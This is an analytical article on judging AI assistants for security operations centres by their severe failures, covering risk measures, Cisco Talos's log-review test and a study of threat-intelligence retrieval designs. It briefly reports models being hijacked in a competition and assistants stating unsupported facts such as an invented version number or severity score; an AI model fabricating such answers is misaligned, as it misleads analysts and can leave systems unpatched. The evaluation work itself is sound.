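Irreversible losses also weaken the argument that a SOC can learn from its errors. If analysts notice that an assistant keeps escalating harmless web crawlers, they can correct it after a few wasted hours. If they discover a blind spot after an attacker has stolen every customer record, correcting it protects only against later thefts.

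Ruin is a real risk for some companies, but the data are too inconsistent to give it a reliable probability. In Cyentia's data, the worst 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue. In Verizon's, the worst 2.5% of claims cost more than 7% of revenue for companies with less than $25 million in revenue, and the equivalent threshold for larger companies is at most 2%. The public record probably overrepresents disasters, because small incidents often go unreported. Insurance claims leave out uninsured losses and stop at the policy limit.

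### The example of aviation

Commercial aviation has a separate target for catastrophic failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that puts the probability of such a failure below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight-hour. An aircraft that missed this target could not make up for it by using less fuel.

The figure is a design target, not a measured rate. To demonstrate it by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead support the target by analyzing the failure rates of parts, the backups, and how faults could combine.

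That kind of argument is harder to make for a SOC assistant because it depends on backups failing independently, and Pan and colleagues doubt that agents sharing a model would. Attackers also look for the weakest part of a network, whereas mechanical faults in an aircraft aren't deliberate. Navaie, writing about AI safety research in general, uses aviation only as an analogy and doesn't propose the same number for AI, where failures are less well defined and conditions keep changing.

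The practice of setting a separate limit on catastrophic failure does carry over, as does demanding stronger evidence where a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. A SOC could let an assistant close alerts about folder scans after a modest test, but require much more before letting it close alerts about administrator accounts. Pan and colleagues add that any claim of reliability has to define what counts as a failure and under what conditions the claim holds. They also say that a change of model, prompt or tool may invalidate the evidence, which means that a good average from last year's model is little guide to how often this year's will fail badly.

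### Whether expected cost already covers severe failures

A defender of averages can answer most of these arguments by pointing out that a correct expected loss already includes every severe failure, weighted by its probability. Correlated misses and attackers' choices change the probabilities, and irreversible harm changes the size of the losses, but the calculation can include both changes. Giving severe failures extra weight would therefore count them twice.

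This is right in principle, provided the costs include bankruptcy and other lasting damage. But the result depends most on the numbers a SOC knows least well.

Suppose a needless escalation costs $10 of an analyst's time, and one missed attack alert in 1,000 leads to an incident like those in Cyentia's data. A missed attack is then about 60 times as costly as a needless escalation using the median loss, and 1,400 times as costly using the mean. For the assistant with the invented record of 1,000 alerts, the expected cost of using the assistant is lower than that of escalating every alert if we use the median, but higher if we use the mean. The mean is the correct figure to use, but a few huge incidents determine it, and the rate of one in 1,000 is a guess.

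Estimates of the mean may settle slowly even with more data. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied more than 150 events that each hit several insured organisations, using the number of victims as a proxy for loss. Events ten times as large were only about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much to the total as the range below it. If that pattern continued without limit, the distribution would have no finite mean.

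Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, calculated that the probability of an incident exposing at least V personal records is proportional to V^−0.7. Such a distribution has a finite mean only if the size of the exponent, here 0.7, is above 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concludes that most cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 follow distributions with an infinite mean.

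Actual losses must have some upper limit, so the expected loss is finite. But it depends on that limit, and averages from short records tend to be too low. Under Maillart and Sornette's formula, a record ten times as long contains about 27 times as much loss. If incidents occur at a steady rate, the average loss per incident would be about 2.7 times as high.

The evidence for such extreme distributions is inconclusive. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution, in which very large events are rarer and the mean is finite. Their estimates for the largest events are also very uncertain. They estimated that an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data would occur about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate across random resamples of the data was 621 years.

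The uncertainty matters only if the cheaper option changes within the plausible range of costs. It does change between 60 and 1,400, so a precise expected cost gives false confidence, and the SOC has good reason to look at the severe failures directly.

### The problem with zero tolerance

A standard that allows no severe failures would rule out every tool and every analyst. The unaided professionals in Microsoft's phishing trial missed 21% of malicious emails. Tsegai and colleagues' best design still missed 3.1% of attack alerts. In Canale's recommended system, the stages before the language model found only 61% of attacks, so removing the model would still leave 39% undetected.

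The worst possible outcome does not help a SOC choose between assistants. With enough attempts, people hijacked all 13 models in the CAISI competition, so the models are equally bad by that standard. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and a buyer should care about that difference.

Preventing one kind of severe failure can cause another. An assistant that escalates at the slightest doubt will miss fewer attacks, but it can send analysts so many alerts that they miss attacks themselves. One that abstains whenever its evidence is incomplete will rarely invent a severity rating, but it may be no help during an incident. A SOC that judges assistants by their severe failures has to decide which failures count and how often it can accept each of them.

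## The case for averages with limits on failure

Once a SOC has decided which failures count and how often it can accept each one, it can reject every assistant that exceeds a limit and pick the one with the best average from the rest. A high average then can't make up for too many missed attacks, but an assistant doesn't have to be flawless to pass.

Finance has a well-developed version of this rule. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, maximize a portfolio's expected return while keeping its average loss in bad outcomes within a limit. Their method allows several limits, so an investor can set a loose one for fairly bad outcomes and a strict one for the very worst. A SOC could likewise set separate limits for missed attacks, invented answers, timeouts and harmful actions.

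For a SOC, the general form is:

Choose the lowest expected cost among assistants for which R(cost) ≤ limit

Here R is a measure of how bad the bad outcomes are. There are four main candidates, and they can lead to different choices.

### Four measures of bad outcomes

Suppose a tester scores each alert by the analyst-hours lost: 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for a needless escalation and 200 for a missed attack.

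A limit on failure probability defines a severe failure by its cost and caps the share of alerts that reach that cost. For example:

P(cost ≥ 200) ≤ 0.1%

The percentile cost, known in finance as value at risk (VaR), fixes the probability instead and reports a cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a given probability α:

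VaR = the smallest z for which P(cost ≤ z) ≥ α

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, or the worst 1% if α is 99%. The worst case is the highest possible loss or, in a test, the highest loss the tester saw.

The table applies these measures to three invented assistants.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless escalations (cost 1) | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |
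| Missed attacks (cost 200) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% | 99.96% |
| Expected cost | 0.10 | 1.025 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 100.5 | 8 |
| Worst case | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The tail averages are easiest to check over 10,000 alerts, where the worst 1% is 100 alerts. A makes 1,000 needless escalations, so its worst 100 alerts take 1 hour each. B's worst 100 are 50 missed attacks and 50 needless escalations, which average 100.5 hours. C's worst 100 are 4 missed attacks and 96 correct verdicts, which average 8 hours.

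C has the best accuracy, expected cost and 99th percentile, while A has the best tail average and worst case. B is more accurate than A, but its expected cost is ten times A's.

### What the measures reward and miss

An assistant scores well on the percentile if its failures are rare enough to fall beyond the chosen level, however large they are. C's misses don't affect its 99th percentile, because they occur on fewer than 1% of alerts. If each of B's misses caused a loss of 200,000 hours instead of 200, B's 99th percentile would still be 1 hour. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this a very serious shortcoming. They also warn that the percentile can jump when the level α rises slightly. B's percentile is 1 hour at 99.5% and 200 hours at any higher level.

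A limit on failure probability is equivalent to a percentile limit. Requiring that at most 0.1% of alerts lose 200 hours or more amounts to requiring a 99.9th percentile below 200. C meets that requirement and B doesn't. Neither kind of limit accounts for how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a failure that loses 200 hours counts the same as one that closes the company.

The worst case, by contrast, reflects the size of a failure but not its frequency, so B and C tie at 200 even though B misses attacks 12.5 times as often.

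The tail average depends on both the size and the frequency of failures, and the share of cases in the tail determines how much each matters. If the tail covers every alert, the tail average is the expected cost. If it covers at most 0.04% of alerts, C's tail average equals its worst case. A has the lower tail average when the tail covers less than 8% of alerts, and C does when it covers more, so no choice of tail is neutral.

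A tail of 1% can also be too wide to add any information. When an assistant errs on fewer than 1% of alerts, the worst 1% contains all its errors, so the tail average is exactly 100 times the expected cost. For C, the tail average is 8 and the expected cost is 0.08. Two assistants as accurate as C would therefore rank the same way on both measures. For the tail average to add information, the tester has to use a smaller tail or calculate the average over real attacks only.

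The definition needs care too, because SOC costs come in lumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper assumed that losses vary smoothly, and described the tail average as the mean of losses above the percentile. For C, that would give 200, because the only costs above its 99th percentile of 0 are missed attacks. Including costs equal to the percentile would give 0.08, the mean of all alerts. Rockafellar and Uryasev solved the problem by taking exactly the worst 1% and splitting any group of equal costs that straddles the boundary:

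CVaR = λ × VaR + (1 − λ) × (mean cost above VaR)

λ = (P(cost ≤ VaR) − α) / (1 − α)

For C, λ is (0.9996 − 0.99) / 0.01 = 0.96, so the tail average is 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 200 = 8. A buyer comparing tail averages from two vendors should first check that both used this definition.

Another problem with the percentile is that its value for a group of alerts can exceed the sum of its values for each alert. C's 99th percentile is 0 for any single alert, so the sum for 100 alerts is also 0. But over a day of 100 alerts with independent errors, C has a 3.9% chance of missing at least one attack, so its 99th percentile for the day is 200 hours.

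*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. One of them, that the risk of a whole never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts, rules out this result. The tail average has this property. C's tail average is 8 hours per alert and about 216 hours for the day, well below the 800 hours that the per-alert figures add up to.

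Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, reply that the percentile meets this condition in most practical applications, so the condition alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. They may be right about ordinary investments, but C's failures are rare and all-or-nothing, the kind of losses for which the percentile fails the condition. A limit must also state the period it covers, since in the example 8 hours per alert and 216 hours per day describe the same assistant.

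None of these measures is enough on its own for choosing an assistant. A rule that escalates every alert never misses an attack, so its tail average and worst case are both 1, the same as A's, but its expected cost is about ten times A's. The third position therefore uses the average to choose among the systems that meet the limits on failure.

### The price of a limit

If the SOC caps the tail average at 10 hours, A and C pass, and C has the lower expected hours per alert. If the cap is 5 hours, only A passes. Using A instead of C adds an expected 0.02 hours per alert, or 20 analyst-hours a day at 1,000 alerts a day.

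If the 200-hour figure is right, those 20 hours are wasted, because a limit can then only raise the expected loss or leave it unchanged.

However, A has the lower expected cost once a missed attack costs more than 250 hours, only a quarter above the estimate. Real estimates are far less precise. The two based on Cyentia's data were 60 and 1,400 times the cost of a needless escalation. C's expected cost would be 0.024 hours per alert with the lower ratio and 0.56 with the higher one, while A's would stay at 0.10. The stricter limit protects against underestimating the cost of a miss, but it adds a substantial 20 hours a day.

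For that purpose, a limit on failure probability is better than a limit on the tail average, because it hardly depends on the cost estimate. The SOC only has to agree that a missed attack is severe and decide how many it can accept. A and C pass with a limit of 0.1%, but only A passes with a limit of 0.01%. Since such a limit counts all severe failures equally, a SOC should have at least two, with the stricter one for the most damaging attacks.

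Pan and colleagues estimate an AI system's risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. The product is an expected harm, so it can't replace a limit, but if testers report the two factors separately, the SOC can apply a limit to either one.

With a fixed limit, a tiny difference in failure rate can decide whether an assistant is accepted. If the cap is 0.1%, the SOC accepts an assistant that misses attacks on 0.099% of alerts and rejects one that misses them on 0.101%, even if the second is much cheaper to run. No affordable test could tell the two apart. A sensible SOC would test further when results are that close to the cap.

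### Cisco Talos's test of 66 settings

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study in August 2026 that applies limits of this kind to AI models for SOC work. It tested 66 combinations of an OpenAI or Anthropic model and a level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

Each AI reviewer examined a set of logs with common Unix command-line tools and judged whether they came from a real network or a generator, scoring them from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). The logs were synthetic, so the correct score was 100, but the instructions left open the possibility that they were real. Talos chose this task because it uses many of the techniques of an incident investigation and produces a single number.

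The logs contained 80,054 records in 20 formats. They covered six hours at a simulated company and included network traffic, firewall and intrusion alerts, activity on Windows and Linux machines, web access and a few emails. Every reviewer received the same logs.

For each setting, Talos ran five rounds with a panel of four reviewers, prompted to act as a threat hunter, a detection engineer, a network forensics analyst and an endpoint analyst. Across all settings, this came to 1,320 planned reviews, before retries. A panel's score was the mean of its reviewers' scores, and a setting's score was the median of its panels' scores. Talos also measured the time and list-price cost per complete panel, including failed attempts.

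The fourth measure was consistency, which Talos defined as the median score minus the lowest. It ignored unusually high scores because a surprisingly good answer doesn't harm a SOC. The table shows all the settings of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, and one setting each for the related models Terra and Luna.

| Setting | Median | Lowest | Median minus lowest | Minutes per panel | Cost per panel |
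|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 95.00 | 1.25 | 33.7 | $55.48 |
| Sol, max | 90.00 | 88.75 | 1.25 | 31.5 | $53.88 |
| Sol, xhigh | 92.75 | 92.00 | 0.75 | 24.7 | $38.55 |
| Sol, high | 87.25 | 70.25 | 17.00 | 16.9 | $28.58 |
| Sol, medium | 81.50 | 80.25 | 1.25 | 11.9 | $15.24 |
| Sol, low | 73.00 | 57.25 | 15.75 | 5.8 | $5.45 |
| Terra, ultra | 58.75 | 48.25 | 10.50 | 23.2 | $18.56 |
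| Luna, low | 58.25 | 46.00 | 12.25 | 3.2 | $0.39 |

Talos then narrowed the settings to a Pareto frontier, which excludes any setting that another equals or beats on all four measures and beats on at least one. Sol at max effort is excluded because Sol at xhigh has a higher median, a smaller gap, a shorter time and a lower cost. Luna at low effort is on the frontier because no other setting that scores as high costs as little as Luna's 39 cents.

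Talos advises a SOC to discard every setting on the frontier that breaks the SOC's own limits on score, consistency, cost or time. If several remain, it suggests starting with the one that has the highest mean score. This is almost identical to the third position, except that it concerns a weak panel rather than a severe failure.

Discarding settings outside the frontier before applying the limits is safe on the four measures, because if a discarded setting meets every limit, so does the one that beats it. But the four measures did not include the share of runs that produced a usable answer, so this step could discard a slightly slower setting that produces usable answers more often.

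### How a limit changes the choice

Suppose a SOC can spend at most $30 per panel. If it chooses by median score, it should pick Sol at high effort, which scores 87.25, compared with 81.50 at medium effort. But the worst panel scored 70.25 at high effort and 80.25 at medium. If the SOC also requires the lowest score to be within 5 points of the median, it should pick medium effort, which is also faster and costs about half as much.

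Sol at high effort is on the frontier despite the 17-point gap, because no cheaper setting matches its median. Only the SOC's limit on consistency excludes it.

Part of the reversal comes from using the median, which does not reflect how far the weak panel fell. The published medians and ranges put the mean for high effort between 80.9 and 84.75, and the mean for medium effort between about 82.5 and 84.2. High effort leads by 5.75 points on the median but by at most 2.3 on the mean, where medium effort may well be ahead.

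The gap between the median and the lowest score is also a poor substitute for the lowest score. Terra at ultra effort has a smaller gap than Sol at low effort (10.5 points against 15.75), yet Terra's worst panel scored 9 points lower. A model that scored 20 every time would have a gap of zero. Talos's separate limit on the minimum acceptable score deals with extreme cases, but a limit on the lowest panel score would be simpler and more direct.

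Even the lowest panel score is an average of four reviewers' scores. Three scores of 93 and one of 2 would average 70.25, and so could four scores close to 70. In the first case, a SOC that relied on a single reviewer would sometimes get an answer that was almost completely wrong.

### Effort, roles and missing answers

Extra reasoning raised costs more reliably than it raised scores. Luna's scores fell at each step up in effort. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points from medium to high, then lost 9.5 from high to xhigh. Panels of the same setting sometimes differed by more than 20 points, so five rounds can't establish that every one of these changes is real. But they are still a reason for a SOC to test the exact effort level it plans to use.

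Median scores across all settings also varied by the reviewer's role, from 43 for threat hunters to 35 for the two forensic and endpoint roles and 31 for detection engineers. All three are below 50, so the typical reviewer leaned towards calling the synthetic logs real. The strong results in the table come from a small part of the field.

Some settings often failed to produce a usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the required output format every time at low and medium effort, but broke it in 10 of 27 attempts at high effort and 15 of 29 at max. After retries, it completed two of five panels at high effort and none at max. Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals or blocked attempts at low or medium effort, one at high, four at xhigh and five at max.

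Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of the main study because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 attempts in early tests. This happened even though the account was in an Anthropic programme that relaxes those safeguards for security professionals. Kassianik and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused in only 5 of 93 runs, so the refusal rate on one security task may be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

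Talos excluded settings with fewer than three complete panels and scored the rest on complete panels only. A setting could therefore lose two of five panels and still get a perfect score, although the lost attempts would raise its time and cost. A SOC that cannot tolerate missing answers needs a separate limit on them.

### Weaknesses of the design

Five rounds are too few to measure rare failures. A setting that produces a weak panel one time in ten has a 59% chance of producing none in five. The low score for Sol at high effort is evidence of inconsistency, but the steady scores at medium effort are only weak evidence of consistency, since they may be due to luck.

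A more basic problem is that every reviewer saw the same synthetic dataset. A reviewer that always answered "100, synthetic" without opening a file would score perfectly every time, take almost no time, cost almost nothing, and beat all 66 settings on every measure. Similarly, if an alert triage test contained only attacks, the best strategy would be to escalate everything.

The scores therefore don't show whether threat hunters did better because they examined the logs better or because their prompt inclined them to distrust what they saw. Adding real logs would distinguish the two explanations, since an overly suspicious reviewer would call those synthetic too.

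The task also differs from finding an intruder. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* describes the generator that produced the logs. The generator builds records in different formats from a single event so that they agree, and it adds harmless activity that looks suspicious. Talos concedes that purely synthetic data won't always fool an experienced analyst. A reviewer might notice an artificial pattern in the background traffic without being good at recognising an attack.

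Finally, a low score here is not a severe failure. A panel that scores 70.25 still leans towards the correct answer, and its score causes no damage such as the loss of a database. Talos presents the study as a method for SOCs to repeat with their own cases, rather than as a ranking to adopt. That is the right way to use it, provided SOCs include harmless as well as malicious cases and run many more rounds.

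### Tighter limits as human review decreases

An assistant's failure does harm only if nobody catches it in time, so the right limit depends on who checks its work:

Highest acceptable failure rate = highest acceptable rate of harm / share of failures that reviewers miss

Suppose a SOC can accept attacks going undetected on 0.01% of alerts. Its analysts review every closed alert and catch 80% of the assistant's misses, so the assistant may miss attacks on up to 0.05% of alerts. C misses them on 0.04% and passes. If the SOC stops the reviews to save time, the limit drops to 0.01% and C fails, even though C hasn't changed. If analysts catch fewer misses than the SOC believes, the 0.05% limit was too loose from the start.

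Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a reliability case before they give a system more autonomy. The case states what the system is for, the conditions it will work in, what counts as a failure, and the evidence from tests and monitoring. Early use should cover only tasks that a person confirms. Irreversible actions should require approval until the controls have worked in real use. A SOC could set a stricter limit at each stage as the assistant moves from drafting verdicts to closing alerts to disconnecting machines.

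Pan and colleagues also advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. In practice, software that the agent can't alter should enforce the limits on its actions. Software can't enforce a limit on missed attacks in the same way, because it can't block a miss it doesn't detect. The SOC has to estimate the rate of missed attacks from tests and later checks of closed alerts.

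Someone also has to set the failure limits. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that security teams should control the safety rules of their own agents, because a model provider's refusals can slow or halt an investigation while an attacker is at work. That argument is about what an agent may do, but it applies at least as well to failure limits, because a provider doesn't know which of a company's servers matter most, and a vendor that sells the assistant gains from a loose limit.

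There are two reasons not to leave every decision to the SOC. Providers' safeguards exist partly to keep attackers from using the same models, and an individual SOC has little reason to weigh that risk. The SOC's interests can also differ from those of the wider organisation, because needless escalations make extra work for analysts, while missed attacks mainly harm the business and its customers. It makes sense for the SOC to set the limits on needless escalations and response times, and for the executives who answer for a breach to set the limits on missed attacks and harmful actions.

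Managers should set the limits before they see any test results. After seeing Talos's figures, a manager who prefers Sol at high effort could set the allowed gap at 20 points, and one who prefers medium effort could set it at 15. Each could then say that their preferred setting had passed.

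## A test of threat-intelligence assistants: unanswerable questions and timeouts

Hamzić and colleagues ran a much larger test than Cisco Talos did. They asked each of four designs 3,300 questions, enough to see how often each fails badly and on what kind of question. They also describe three failures from their logs, including the 39-minute search.

### Four ways to find an answer

The four designs answer questions about the same threat reports using the same language models, but they find their evidence differently.

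Text retrieval is ordinary RAG. For each question, the software fetches the three pieces of text closest in meaning, each 200 characters long.

The graph-only design works from a database of facts. Its entries, such as attacker groups, pieces of malware and flaws, are connected by links such as "uses" and "exploits". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read the reports and wrote the commands that filled the database. To answer a question, the model receives three similar questions with their queries, along with the schema, which lists the types of entry, link and property that the database can hold. It then writes its own query. If the query is invalid or finds nothing, the software returns it to the model with the error and asks for another, up to 25 times. Once a query finds something, the model turns the result into a sentence.

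Links help with questions that combine facts. To find which flaws the group behind a piece of malware has exploited, a query can follow links from the malware to the group and then to the flaws, even if those facts came from different reports. Text retrieval finds the answer only if the three pieces of text it retrieves happen to contain all of these facts.

In the critique design, the model also checks the query against the question and the schema, notes any mistakes and rewrites it. It can do this up to six times but rarely needs to do so more than once. Hamzić and colleagues describe this design as starting from the graph-only design's output, yet in one logged case it finished in 4.9 seconds while the graph-only design took 736 seconds. Either the review starts before the retries run out, or the reported times leave out the graph-only stage, in which case the critique design is much slower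 than reported.

The hybrid design runs a graph query and a text search in parallel, and the model merges the results, relying on the graph for exact facts. The text search covers short descriptions of the database's entries and links, not the original reports, so neither search can find a fact that GPT-5.2 left out of the database.

### Where the questions came from

The reports come from CTINexus, a public collection of 150 threat reports. Each run used 15 randomly chosen reports and 66 questions. Hamzić and colleagues ran each of five models ten times, for a total of 660 questions per model and 3,300 overall.

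The table gives each design's average gain over text retrieval, in points on the 50-point judge score.

| Question type | Questions per run | Graph-only | Critique | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (a property of one entry) | 15 | +13.04 | +22.81 | +18.22 |
| Single-hop (one link) | 15 | +5.26 | +15.42 | +14.98 |
| Multi-hop (several links, or a count) | 15 | +10.37 | +17.64 | +15.18 |
| Guided (themes an analyst might raise) | 16 | −17.67 | −8.74 | +4.32 |
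| Unanswerable | 5 | −11.80 | +1.20 | −4.84 |
| All | 66 | +1.34 | +10.68 | +11.68 |

The graph-only design's overall gain of 1.34 points averages large gains on some types of question with large losses on others, so it depends on the mix of questions. In each run, 5 of the 66 questions (about 8%) were unanswerable. If unanswerable questions made up about 17%, and the other types kept their proportions, the gain would disappear. Nobody knows the share in a working SOC, where analysts can't tell in advance what the reports contain.

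The questions also favour the graph, because a model wrote the simple, single-hop and multi-hop ones from the same commands that filled the database. The database therefore always held their answers, and none of them tested a fact that GPT-5.2 had missed. Hamzić and colleagues checked that all 63 vulnerability catalogue numbers in one set of reports had reached the database, but they had no similar check for attacker groups or malware.

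The guided questions avoid much of this problem because a model based them on themes in an Australian government report on cyber threats. On those questions, the hybrid design performed best and text retrieval came second, ahead of the graph-only and critique designs.

Text retrieval was also an unusually weak baseline, because it gave the model only three 200-character excerpts, or roughly 90 words. The whole collection of 15 reports, averaging 137 words each, comes to about 2,000 words, which is short enough to give the model in full. Hamzić and colleagues kept the excerpts small to avoid overloading the model, but 2,000 words are unlikely to do that. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal, 2026) used eight 600-word passages for its text baseline, more than twice the length of this whole collection.

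With one model, text retrieval failed on 52.0% of simple questions but only 20.6% of guided ones, probably because the excerpts were small. A simple question often depends on a single sentence, which a search that returns 90 words can easily miss. Larger excerpts would probably close part of the gap to the other designs, so the gains in the table likely overstate the value of a graph.

### What the average hides

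Hamzić and colleagues also report how the scores were distributed. They count a score of 10 or less as near zero.

| | Text retrieval | Graph-only | Critique | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 31.7% | 55.0% | 69.5% | 74.8% |
| In between | 41.5% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 20.3% |
| Near zero | 26.8% | 26.7% | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| Mean score | 29.4 | 34.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 |

The graph-only design gave many more perfect answers than text retrieval but just as many near-zero ones. Hamzić and colleagues use this pattern to explain why the graph design's average gain was only 1.34 points. But the means in this table differ by 4.7 points, so the two results can't come from the same set of questions.

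The average gain of 1.34 covers all 3,300 questions, since the gains by question type average to that figure when weighted by number of questions. The shares almost certainly cover only the 660 questions for one model, because a related analysis of the judge's ratings includes 2,640 judgments over ten runs, which is 660 questions times four designs. That model was probably GPT-5.2, because no other model was slow enough to match the response times reported with these scores. The all-or-nothing pattern is therefore evidence about one model, although the large gains and losses by question type suggest something similar across all five.

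On this evidence, a SOC choosing by answer quality would pick the hybrid whether it looked at the mean or at near-zero answers. Severe failures matter more in the choice between the hybrid and the critique design. Their average gains across all models differ by only 1 point, and with GPT-5.2 the critique design took 9.5 seconds per question while the hybrid took 46.9. A SOC that looked only at average quality and speed could reasonably choose the critique design, but with GPT-5.2 it would get 2.4 times as many near-zero answers as with the hybrid. The hybrid would narrowly meet a 5% limit on such answers, and the critique design would exceed it.

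Other researchers also tend to repeat the averages. In their review of earlier work, Kabra and colleagues cite the hybrid's gain of up to 35% on multi-hop questions and leave out the severe failures.

### The 39-minute search

The question that caused this search asked which exact version of the file-transfer product, GoAnywhere MFT, was vulnerable to the flaw CVE-2024-0204. The graph-only design proceeded as follows:

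1. The model wrote a query for a property called "affected_version", which did not exist.
2. The query found nothing. The software treated the empty result as a failed query and asked for a new one.
3. The model tried "version", "vulnerable_version" and "product_version". Every query either failed the software's checks or found nothing.
4. After 25 attempts and 2,348 seconds, the software stopped and returned an empty answer.

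The attempts took an average of 94 seconds. No property name could have worked, but the loop gave the model no way to report that the information was missing.

Text retrieval answered the same question in 1.3 seconds, naming a specific version that the reports did not support. The critique design also answered. The hybrid found no evidence in either search and declined to answer after 18.7 seconds.

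The question was unanswerable from the reports in the database, but the answer was public. The maker's advisory, Fortra's *Authentication Bypass in GoAnywhere MFT* (2024), lists versions 6.x from 6.0.1 and 7.x before 7.4.1 as affected. Text retrieval's answer may have been right if the model had learned it from the advisory during training, but an analyst couldn't have told from the reports. The most useful reply would have been that the reports don't give the version and that the analyst should check the maker's advisory.

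The loop can also fail to find an answer that is in the database. Another question was which flaw the attacker group APT37 had exploited in an incident involving Internet Explorer. The graph-only design used the wrong name for a link, spent all 25 attempts looking for a pattern that did not exist, and returned nothing after 736 seconds. The critique design corrected the name on its first review and found the flaw, CVE-2022-41128.

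This second failure is arguably worse for the SOC, because an empty answer about APT37 could persuade an analyst that the reports don't cover the incident, while an empty answer about GoAnywhere is consistent with what the reports contain.

### Refusals and faithfulness

Hamzić and colleagues measured behaviour on unanswerable questions in several ways. The percentages below come from 50 questions, so they are rough.

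| | Text retrieval | Graph-only | Critique | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly refused | 0% | 44% | 0% | 76% |
| Judged unfaithful (2 or less out of 5) | 10% | 46% | 4% | 20% |
| Judge score of 15 or less out of 50 | 6% | 46% | 4% | 20% |

The analysis counts every answer except a refusal as "overconfident". By that measure, the critique design was overconfident on all 50 questions, but the judge found only two of its answers unfaithful.

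A response can be faithful without counting as a refusal, because the refusal measure is a yes-or-no label for whether the assistant explicitly declined to answer. For example, an assistant asked for the vulnerable version might reply that CVE-2024-0204 is a flaw in GoAnywhere MFT. The reply is faithful because the reports support it, but it neither answers the question nor declines to answer it.

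The critique design may often produce replies like this because no step requires the model to determine whether the question has an answer. The review step checks the query against the question and the schema, and is expected to produce a better query. When a property doesn't exist, the obvious correction is to query one that does. The new query returns a result, which the model describes accurately.

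The label may also have missed some refusals. Under the scoring rules, a plain refusal earns at least 45 points, and an invented answer should earn very few. If text retrieval had invented an answer to all 50 questions, most of its scores should have been very low, but only three were 15 or less. Many of its other answers probably said, in wording the label did not detect, that the reports lacked the information. Some did not, such as the answer with the invented severity score of 9.1.

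The two measures therefore rank different designs first. The hybrid is best at refusing, while the critique design has the best average rank from the judge on unanswerable questions. A SOC mainly needs to know how often an assistant states a specific fact that its sources don't contain, and neither measure counts exactly that. An invented version number can leave a vulnerable server unpatched, which is worse than the minute an analyst loses to a vague but accurate reply.

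Results for the graph-only design also varied widely with the choice of reports. Across the ten runs, the standard deviation of its average score on unanswerable questions was 45% of the mean, compared with 9–15% for the other designs. Some variation is inevitable with five such questions per run, but all four designs faced the same questions.

### The claim that every unanswerable question collapsed

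Hamzić and colleagues' conclusion gives the graph-only design a "100% collapse rate on unanswerable queries", where a collapse is a near-zero score. The figure comes from a breakdown of GPT-5.2's results, which lists these collapses:

| Question type | Collapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 50 | 50 |
| Guided | 8 | 160 |
| Multi-hop | 7 | 150 |
| Single-hop | 1 | 150 |
| Simple | 0 | 150 |
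| All | 66 | 660 |

This breakdown conflicts with other results in the same paper. In the table of refusals and faithfulness, only 46% of unanswerable questions scored 15 or less. That share includes every score of 10 or less, so it should be at least as high as the collapse rate, but it is lower. The design also correctly refused to answer 44% of these questions, and a clear refusal can't score near zero.

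The total is also wrong. Sixty-six collapses are 10% of 660 answers, but the model comparison lists a 27% collapse rate for GPT-5.2, or about 178 answers. These figures cannot describe the same set of scored answers.

The higher total is more credible because it matches both the 26.7% of near-zero answers in the score distribution and the number of failures in a separate analysis of response times. The breakdown with 66 collapses matches none of these figures.

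If the breakdown is wrong, unanswerable questions were not the graph-only design's main problem. The next table shows how often each design scored 15 or less.

| Question type | Text retrieval | Graph-only | Critique | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 20.6% | 82.5% | 18.1% | 3.1% |
| Unanswerable | 6.0% | 46.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Multi-hop | 47.3% | 16.7% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Multi-hop with counts or lists | 44.4% | 15.3% | 26.4% | 22.2% |
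| Simple | 52.0% | 11.3% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| All, including single-hop | 37.0% | 33.3% | 13.2% | 6.7% |

The graph-only design scored 15 or less on 220 questions, of which 132 were guided and only 23 were unanswerable. Guided questions often involve ideas that the schema can't represent, so the design fails even when the original reports contain the answer. A SOC that fixed only how the design handles unanswerable questions would still have about 90% of these failures.

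Each design is also weak on a particular type of question, which the overall failure rate hides. The hybrid fails on 6.7% of all questions but on more than a fifth of those that ask for a count or a list. Since the designs tend to fail on different questions, combining two of them might help. A SOC can compare the designs' failure rates on the types of questions its analysts ask.

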